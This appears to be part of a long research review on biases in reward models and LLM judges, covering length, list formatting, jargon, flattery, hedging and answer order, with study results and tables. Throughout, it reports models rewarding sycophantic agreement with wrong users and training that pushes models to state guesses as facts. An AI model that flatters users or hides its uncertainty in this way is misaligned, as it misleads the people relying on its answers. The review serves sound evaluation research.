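### Length, information and quality

One objection to this argument is that longer answers are often better, so raters, reward models and judges could all favour them for good reason. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* by splitting quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the question.

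They then had GPT-4 write answers under various instructions and judge them against its own ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but no more informative, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers that covered the question more thoroughly won. So, at least in these tests, GPT-4 mostly preferred information rather than length itself.

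When people judged some of the same answers, they preferred the detailed answer to the ordinary one 61.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4. Concise answers won 10.8% of the time with people and 16.0% with GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore chose both detailed and concise answers more often than people did, whereas a simple length bias would have led it to choose concise ones less often. The result is also a problem for length-controlled win rates, because they adjust a benchmark score for length whether or not the extra text was useful.

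One question in the study asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of around 600 words about context, nuance and potential harm, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the extra information was not needed to answer the question.

Reward models also score detailed answers highly. Hu and colleagues gave ten reward models concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4, and all ten ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but people had also preferred the detailed answers, so the reward models could equally have learned what people like.

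Stricter tests hold the content fixed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, argue that natural pairs of answers can't isolate the effect of length, because answers that differ in length nearly always differ in content too. They start with a pair in which the reward model prefers the longer answer, then rewrite one answer to match the other's length while keeping its meaning. If the preference reverses in most such rewrites, they conclude that length had decided it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the same idea to school mathematics, where an answer can run to hundreds of words and still be correct, and tests whether length outweighs correctness in reward models' scores.

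Kim and colleagues use an automatic classifier to check that padded answers keep their meaning. Padding can still make an answer harder to read, so a preference for the shorter version is hard to interpret. A preference for the padded version is clearer evidence of bias, and Soumik found this preference in Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models.

### A judge without a length effect

Another way to deal with the objection is to keep natural answers and adjust for their content statistically. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, from August 2026, does this for answers to scientific questions. Its regression estimates how much extra length raises an answer's chance of winning when the amount of unique content, number of citations and variety of sources stay the same. The larger of its two datasets, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs.

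On SciArena, when the difference in length between two answers grew by one standard deviation, the longer answer's chance of winning rose by 10.1 percentage points with Llama 3.3 70B as judge, 11.1 with Gemma 3 27B and 9.4 with Qwen3 30B. Length had no detectable effect on the choices of Skywork-Critic-70B or the researchers who voted on the site. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

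Skywork-Critic may lack the length effect because its developers trained it specifically to compare answers, whereas the other three judges are general chat models. It is a tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, yet it differed by about 10 points from Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same family and size. Architecture or pretraining alone is therefore unlikely to produce the effect.

That fits the view that length bias depends on how developers build the preference data, but does not prove it, because the study did not examine Skywork's training pairs and the two models were also trained for different tasks. A controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues provides evidence against this view: reward models trained on Skywork's preference data still preferred padded answers. The data may have weakened the link between length and preference for some kinds of answer but not others.

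The smaller dataset, ResearchQA, shows how much human preferences for length can vary. Across its 169 pairs, the same increase in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points with people, but by only 5.9 to 11.2 points with Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Skywork again showed no significant effect, so it was furthest from the human raters here. Every pair came from the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the apparent effect of length may partly reflect a preference for one model's answers. Still, training a reward model on the ResearchQA choices would teach it to favour length, while training it on the SciArena votes probably would not.

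## Do their tastes in formatting, jargon and flattery match the preference data?

Reward models strongly favour answers formatted as lists, which also tend to be the preferred answers in the preference data the models learned from. But the models also favour padded and vague answers, which tend to be the rejected ones in the same data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found both patterns in the most direct comparison so far of training labels, reward models, prompted judges and people. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, flattery and vagueness.

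### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. Testing flattery requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" To test vagueness, they chose questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

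GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to add the feature. Language models tend to tidy any text they rewrite, so a reward model might prefer the rewrite to the original for its grammar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting the answer a second time to take the feature out again. The test then compares the two rewrites, so the effects of tidying should cancel out.

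Reber and colleagues checked this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how an opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. GPT-4o corrected the typos as it rewrote the reviews, so comparing originals with single rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the score. With double rewriting, the measured effect stayed near zero however many typos they added.

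The side effects cancel only if adding the feature and removing it have the same ones, which is doubtful for length. In the exercise example, the padded answer turns "strengthens muscles" into "muscular fortification through resistance training", so it is more technical as well as longer. Shortening it would probably remove the technical wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues also started every pair by adding the feature, so the version without it had gone through one more rewrite. Reber and colleagues started from both kinds of answer and found that the direction of the rewrite can change the result substantially.

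### What people and models chose

Three people recruited online compared the answers in each pair, except in the vagueness pairs, which three of the paper's authors judged. Four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and trained on the Skywork preference dataset, scored the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also prompted to compare them. The table shows how often the answer with more of a feature won. Its first column covers a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs and counts only those in which the two answers differed on the feature.

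| Feature | Training labels | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | about the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | 46% | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Vagueness | under half | well below the reward models | about 61% |
| Flattery | no reliable figure | about 50% | slightly below people |

The reward models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, the largest skew in the table, but people chose them about as often. The models' miscalibration on structure was about 15%, the lowest of the five. They chose the technical version slightly less than half the time, while people chose it only a fifth of the time, and miscalibration on jargon was above 50%. Two raters choosing jargon independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which technical answers people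 would choose.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The prompted judges disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did.

Some of this disagreement reflects noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among their raters as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people tossing coins would average 75%. The raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, although the option to vote for a tie lowers these figures a little. On length, all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs, so no judge could match the majority closely. The overall human preference for shorter answers is probably real, though, since 33.7% is more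 than three standard errors below an even split.

### Most of the labels came from a model

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as the choices of "human annotators". That is true of only a small part of the dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list four main sources for its 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
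| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | scores from ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | people's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | a rule based on whether the answer refused |

Liu and colleagues list the WildGuardMix labels as human, but they built these pairs mechanically, with a refusal as the chosen answer when the request is harmful and as the rejected answer when it is harmless. The four reward models were trained on a second version of the dataset, which Skywork made after the first was found to overlap with RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the overlap came from a Magpie dataset, so the shares in the second version may differ slightly.

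For each Magpie prompt, a Llama model wrote five answers and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how ArmoRM was trained on eight datasets with 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, so they lowered the small model's scores by hand.

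The preference for lists in the training labels may therefore reflect ArmoRM's bias as much as anyone's considered preference. The match between labels and reward models is still evidence that preference data can pass on a formatting bias, but it is much weaker evidence that the bias came from human raters.

### Why the labels and the reward models disagree

The preference labels match the reward models' choices on structure and roughly match them on jargon, where both are close to an even split. They do not match on length, because the reward models preferred padding, while the longer answer was chosen in 44.6% of the sampled pairs and rejected in 51.6%. Vague answers were also mostly rejected.

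Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models magnify small imbalances in the data. They point out that the five features are nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but the average correlations behind this comparison, +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, have opposite signs. Magnification could explain the result for structure, where the labels, people and models all lean the same way, but it can't turn a lean against long answers into a preference for them.

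One possible explanation is that the average hides differences within the dataset. About 46% of the pairs are Magpie questions on mathematics or coding, whereas the test of length used everyday chat questions. The OffsetBias pairs were designed to counter biases such as a preference for length, by pairing good answers with polished ones that contain specific errors. If, for example, 40% of the pairs were ordinary chat and the longer answer won 55% of those but only 40% of the rest, it would win 46% overall. A reward model that learned this difference between chat and the other pairs would still favour length in chat. Measuring how often the longer answer wins for each source and type of question would test this explanation.

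The feature labels are also crude. GPT-4o labeled jargon, vagueness and lists in the training pairs using a prompt that marked the answers as "chosen" and "rejected". Those marks may have made it more likely to label the rejected answer vague, so the apparent lean against vagueness could partly come from the prompt. For flattery, the study searched for exclamations such as "Great question!", which misses answers that simply endorse the user's opinion, so the table gives no training figure for flattery.

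Rewriting the answers may have added differences other than the intended one. GPT-4o was instructed to touch on a wide range of aspects in the vague version and to explore one aspect in depth in the specific version, so a reward model could prefer the vague version for its coverage. The paper's example of a vague answer is also a bullet list, so some of the preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. The models may also have acquired some of these tastes in pretraining.

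### Flattery in the preference data

Researchers had linked flattery to preference data before this study. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data on 23 features. A statistical model using only these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

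Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer above a correction 95% of the time, but this comparison favored flattery, because the corrections gave no explanation and each flattering answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

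During Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model, two of the three measured forms of flattery increased. In a separate test, using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms. Claude 2 already showed flattery before reinforcement learning began, so preference training cannot have been the only source.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Helpful and Harmless data, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five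 countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and many of the larger gaps occurred where agreement was appropriate. But among pairs whose answers differed in agreement, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. Longer answers had a similar advantage in Stack, and that was enough to give a reward model a strong length bias. Even when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Helpful and Harmless data, though Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. Votes like those in Chatbot Arena could teach a model to flatter people who are wrong.

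### Flattery in judges

This might help explain why prompted judges chose flattering answers much more often than the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. Unlike Chatbot Arena voters, who read answers to their own opinions, those people read answers to somebody else's. If commercial models were trained on votes by the users themselves, they may have learned to favor agreement more than outside raters do. The companies' preference data are not public, so outsiders cannot check this.

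The judges can probably recognise flattery, even if their choices don't reflect it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), models scored answers written at five levels of validation, and their flattery scores rose steadily with each level. Being able to score flattery doesn't mean a model will mark it down when asked which answer is better.

Grading instructions can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into rubrics, then trained a small Llama model to score well on them. Rubrics that emphasised a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played it down. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked the 20 values most likely to cause it, and randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and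 reduced it in others. Still, the result shows that a rubric can lead a judge to reward flattery without any preference for flattery in human labels.

Reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then sided with the user in these shares of cases:

| Reward model | Starting model | Sided with the wrong user |
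|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 23.7% |
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% |
| Ai2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa v3 large | 63.3% |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so the differences between them probably come from their starting models, including their size. The two Llama models started from the same model but differ by 27 points, which suggests that training matters at least as much. The Ai2 model also agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, compared with 89.3% for its Skywork counterpart, so part of its problem may be a general tendency to agree with users. The researchers tried to remove flattery by editing the models' internal activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

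### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

To reduce the five biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, for instance by turning prose into a list. They kept the original chosen answer and labelled the rewritten one as rejected, so the feature appeared only in the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they also included some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples.

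The changes below are in percentage points, and a fall in miscalibration means closer agreement with people.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

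After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all of the drop came from vagueness and jargon. The intervals for the other three features include zero. They may be too wide, because the calculation treats the results before and after retraining as separate samples even though they come from the same pairs.

Miscalibration rose for structure and flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Training them to penalize these features moved them further from people's preferences. A developer who looked only at the original 89.5% skew would have treated structure as the most urgent bias to fix, and correcting it would have made the model worse.

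On length, the retrained models chose the padded answer much less often but agreed with people only slightly more. If every changed choice moved towards the shorter answer, then out of 100 pairs, about nine changes made the models agree with people and six made them disagree. The models had become less likely to choose long answers in general, without learning which ones people dislike. The raters often disagreed about length, so there may not have been much more for the models to learn.

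Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together had similar effects. The models still chose the padded answer 45.2% of the time, well above the human rate of 33.7%, but their rate for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

The retraining can't show whether the original data created the biases. It also lacked a comparison group retrained on the same number of pairs without the added feature. The researchers used the same rewriting prompts for the training pairs and the test, so the models may partly have learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes in response to those prompts. The researchers didn't retrain any of the three prompted judges, so it is unclear whether similar data would reduce those judges' much stronger preference for flattery.

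Data curation can also overcorrect a bias, as it has in some later reward models. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes a much larger effort, in which people and models together curated 40 million pairs for the Skywork V2 models. *One Bias After Another* found that several recent reward models, trained on data selected to remove length bias, now penalise long answers to mathematics questions and sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Lamparth and colleagues found overconfidence after a length penalty, and they name flattery as another bias likely to grow when developers correct only for length.

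## Why do judges mark down expressions of uncertainty?

Many language-model judges give an answer a lower score when it contains a hedge, a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". Preference data slightly favor answers without hedges, so preference training may have taught judges this penalty. But hedged answers are wrong more often than emphatic ones, so part of the penalty could reflect a reasonable guess about quality.

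Hedges are easy to confuse with emphatic wording and stated confidence scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of Mauritania. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" is emphatic, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is hedged. A model can also give the plain answer and add a score, such as "Confidence: 9". Many judges penalise hedges without favouring emphasis.

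### Adding hedges to finished answers

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to measure how much such wording changes a judge's verdict. They took the 20 hedges and 20 emphatic phrases that chat models used most often and had GPT-4o insert them into existing answers. People then checked that the new versions read naturally.

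In one part of EMBER, the judge receives a factual question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and marks the candidate correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five judges accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
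| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by 19 points, while emphasis lowered it by 1.5. On GPT-4's wrong answers, hedges raised its accuracy from 82.1% to 88.6%, but this was because it rejected hedged answers more often in general. On correct answers from another chatbot, hedges lowered its accuracy by only 6.6 points. A judge that must return a strict verdict may also treat some hedges as refusals, such as the EMBER answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but".

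The other part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, which the judge compares in both orders. Adding a hedge only to the correct answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. Adding emphasis to the correct answer also lowered the accuracy of all five judges, but for each judge the drop from hedges was two to three times as large.

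Judges may mark down emphatic answers partly because the wording is clumsy. One emphatic answer in EMBER reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds." When *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) instead made the phrasing of one answer more assertive, verdicts under the baseline grading prompt moved towards that answer by about 4 to 11 percentage points. A confident tone may therefore help an answer even when an explicit claim of certainty does not.

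Lee and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, without requiring that exactly one be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons, but only 22.8% after its answers were hedged. This drop of 35.8 points is larger than the 16.5-point drop on the benchmark, where the same judge's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0% when the correct answer was hedged. Much of the difference arises because the two models' answers were more evenly matched than the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers. Hedging on the benchmark divided the correct answer's odds of winning by about three, and the same change in odds would lower a win rate of 58.6% to about 32%.

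### Judges tested since EMBER

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested later models with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash toned down the answer that people had preferred and made the other answer more assertive. The researchers then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong:

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
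|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B, tuned for judging | 68.4% |

The edit changes both answers, so these figures combine any penalty for tentative wording with any reward for assertive wording. They may also understate the bias, because the researchers kept an edited pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human choice. This filter could exclude pairs whose wording misleads a strong judge.

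Hedges can also lower scores when a judge sees one answer at a time. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models graded job interviews that had the same technical content but used either hedged or confident wording. Llama 70B found at least basic competence in 7 of 11 confident interviews and 2 of 11 hedged ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the penalty also occurs outside chatbot benchmarks.

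There is less evidence on the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 judges for nine biases, but did not test how they treat hedging.

Judges may disagree more about how much a hedge matters than about whether an answer contains one. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. After they excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This is only indirect evidence, because the average covers many attributes besides uncertainty.

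### Hedges in the preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for the origin of the penalty in four preference datasets used to train an early reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly rarer in chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. When the researchers compared pairs directly, they found that annotators had preferred plain texts to both hedged and emphatic ones.

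This difference is small, and annotators may have rejected hedged texts because they were more often wrong or vague, rather than because they were hedged. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its labels may be weak evidence of human preferences.

The reward model's preference was much stronger. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings received an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean a 99.7% chance of choosing the plain one.

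These scores overstate the penalty on complete answers. *One Bias After Another* later tested the same reward model on full sentences that gave a wrong answer. The hedged version scored higher than the plain one in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The scores for openings would imply less than 1%.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also asked models from different training stages multiple-choice questions and told them to express their certainty. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the model trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in a similar way. The change therefore seems to appear with RLHF, although some chat models, including the smallest Llama 2, still used more hedges.

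RLHF increased emphasis even though neither the annotators nor the reward model preferred it to plain wording, probably because of the prompts. When the prompts didn't ask for expressions of certainty, the models used them in only about 5% of answers. Asking for them steered the models away from plain statements, and the reward model scored emphasis higher than expressions of uncertainty. However, these results concern writing, and Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did not test whether the same training changed how the models judge.

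Changing the preference data can change how a reward model responds to hedges. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model was trained on pairs whose chosen answers contained more hedges than the rejected ones. The correlation between two answers' difference in reward and their difference in hedges then rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen answers were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so the hedges may not have caused the whole increase.

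### Stated confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) tested whether reward models prefer answers with high stated confidence. They made two copies of each answer, added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other, and told the reward model what the scale meant. The models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. They also chose bad answers over good ones much more often when the bad answer had a high score and the good one had a low score.

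Chat models also came to express more confidence during preference training. When Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each answer, the instruction-tuned versions gave a wide range of scores, while versions trained further with RLHF or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so reward models probably did not learn this bias directly from the labels. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to numerical confidence scores, or they may have learned to associate high scores with quality during pretraining.

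To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues trained reward models further on copies of each chosen and rejected answer with high and low scores. For each pair, training minimised:

−log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The corrected reward model rewards high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RLHF with this model reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RLHF. Asking for confidence scores during RLHF without correcting the reward model gave worse calibration.

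### Removing the penalty from a reward model

The penalty for hedges persists in much newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested four of them, along with the older OpenAssistant model, on right and wrong answers, both plain ("The answer is...") and hedged ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). Its desired ranking, from best to worst, is plain right, hedged right, hedged wrong and plain wrong. When the right answer was hedged, the models chose it over a plain wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average.

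The researchers then removed much of this penalty without retraining the models. A reward model converts a request and an answer into a list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each activation h that lies along p:

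h_new = h − (p · h)p

For example, if p is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The score can no longer depend on the activation's position along p, although other parts of the activation may still carry information about hedging. The table shows the effect on Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the study was written.

| Benchmark | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer unhedged, before and after | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer, before and after |
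|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7%, 60.2% | 26.5%, 68.1% |
| MMLU | 2.4%, 47.1% | 46.3%, 73.0% |
| PlausibleQA | 8.3%, 76.0% | 66.8%, 81.1% |
| BIG-bench | 10.0%, 55.7% | 43.0%, 66.5% |

In the middle column, 50% would mean no overall preference and 100% would mean the model always produced the desired ranking. The edit therefore removed a nearly absolute penalty for expressing uncertainty, but it did not make the model reward uncertainty reliably. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 89.4% to 89.3%.

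The edit also made the model's preference depend more on whether it ranked the answers correctly. Before the edit, the model almost always preferred a plain right answer to a hedged one on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, even on questions where it ranked a wrong answer above the right one. After the edit, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time when it did not.

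The size of the penalty depends on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B was also in JudgeBiasBench, where the change in tone reversed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts. The answers in *One Bias After Another* were single sentences without reasoning, so the hedge made up much of the text and the model had little else to judge. In longer answers, a few tentative phrases probably matter less. Even in the short-answer test, Ai2's reward model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA before any edit.

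Reward models treated stated confidence differently from hedging. The researchers added low, medium or high confidence to each right answer and checked whether the level each model preferred tracked that model's accuracy. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation of the five, at 0.35, despite its severe penalty for hedges. Fully removing the directions linked to stated confidence reduced this to 0.13, though the same edit raised the correlation for a related Qwen-based model from 0.18 to 0.39. Some models evidently use stated confidence sensibly, and removing those directions can discard useful information.

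### Do people share the penalty?

Lee and colleagues found that people almost never penalized hedging. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 EMBER answers against the reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy, also measured across correct and incorrect answers combined, fell by about 10 points on the full set when the answers were hedged.

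In a trivia game run by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 25 participants saw a difficult question and the opening of an AI system's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on plain openings 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones less than 10%.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. People can ignore a hedge when they have a reference answer, but they treat it as a warning when they don't know the answer. GPT-4o had the reference answer in EMBER, so it was wrong to penalize hedges. It's harder to say whether judges are too harsh in ordinary chatbot comparisons, since neither study had people choose between hedged and plain versions of the same complete answer.

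### When should a hedge cost something?

When a judge can't check an answer, a hedge can be useful evidence that the answer is wrong. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. EMBER and *One Bias After Another* remove this link by adding hedges to both right and wrong answers. A judge that learned the link from natural text would therefore look biased in both tests.

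A hedge can make even a correct answer less useful, because the reader may still need to check it. Models can also overuse hedges to avoid being marked wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, therefore allows one to three hedges in a typical caption and reduces the reward if there are more.

A simple scoring scheme shows how large the penalty for hedging should be. Suppose a judge gives a plain answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a hedged answer 0.8 if it is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score is q for a plain answer and 0.4 + 0.4q for a hedged one, so it should hedge whenever it is less than 67% sure. If a hedged right answer also scored 1 point, the model would gain by hedging whenever it had any doubt, and its hedges would carry little information.

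If a judge scores wrong answers lower when they are hedged, the model being judged never gains by hedging, however unsure it is. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored wrong answers this way on GSM8K. This fault is more serious than scoring hedged right answers slightly lower, because a model trained on such rewards would learn to state its guesses as facts.

EMBER's ideal judge would give an answer the same verdict whether or not it was hedged. That standard is right for marking answers against a reference, but using it as a training reward would not encourage a model to express doubt, because an answer would score the same with or without the hedge.

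## Why does the order of the answers matter?

Ordinary preference training is an unlikely source of position bias because reward models and DPO both process each answer separately, so the order of the answers is never part of the model's input. If raters tend to pick whichever answer they see first, this adds errors to the labels, but the model can't learn a preference for a position from them. It could learn a related bias only if raters always saw one kind of answer first, and the bias would be towards that kind of answer.

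The bias more likely comes from the way language models process text. A judge has the first answer in context when it processes the second, but not the other way around.

### How training can still add a bias

Training can create position bias directly when developers tune a judge on pairs of answers in a single prompt. Suppose the better answer comes first in 60% of the training examples. The best fit then gives the first answer a lead of about 0.41 points, the same lead that long answers get from a 60–40 preference for them. Developers can avoid this by including every pair in both orders. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes a method that trains against the bias by rewarding a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, as well as for giving the right one.

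A chat model that wasn't tuned to judge might still learn a similar habit, for example from multiple-choice questions whose correct options appear in some positions more often than others. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models.

### What the causal mask does

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from the input. The causal mask restricts this mix to the token itself and the tokens before it. When answer A comes first in a judge's prompt, the tokens of answer B can therefore draw on A, but not the reverse. The verdict comes last and can draw on both. Swapping the answers changes how the model processes each of them.

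Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the mask also gives early text more weight as the layers accumulate. For example, if each of three tokens attends equally to itself and everything before it, the third token is an even mix of all three after one layer. In the next layer, it becomes an even mix of the updated tokens, and the updated second token is already half the first. The first token's share of the mix rises to 61%, while the second has 28% and the third 11%. After three layers the first token has 79%, and with enough layers it would have almost all the weight, regardless of the text's content.

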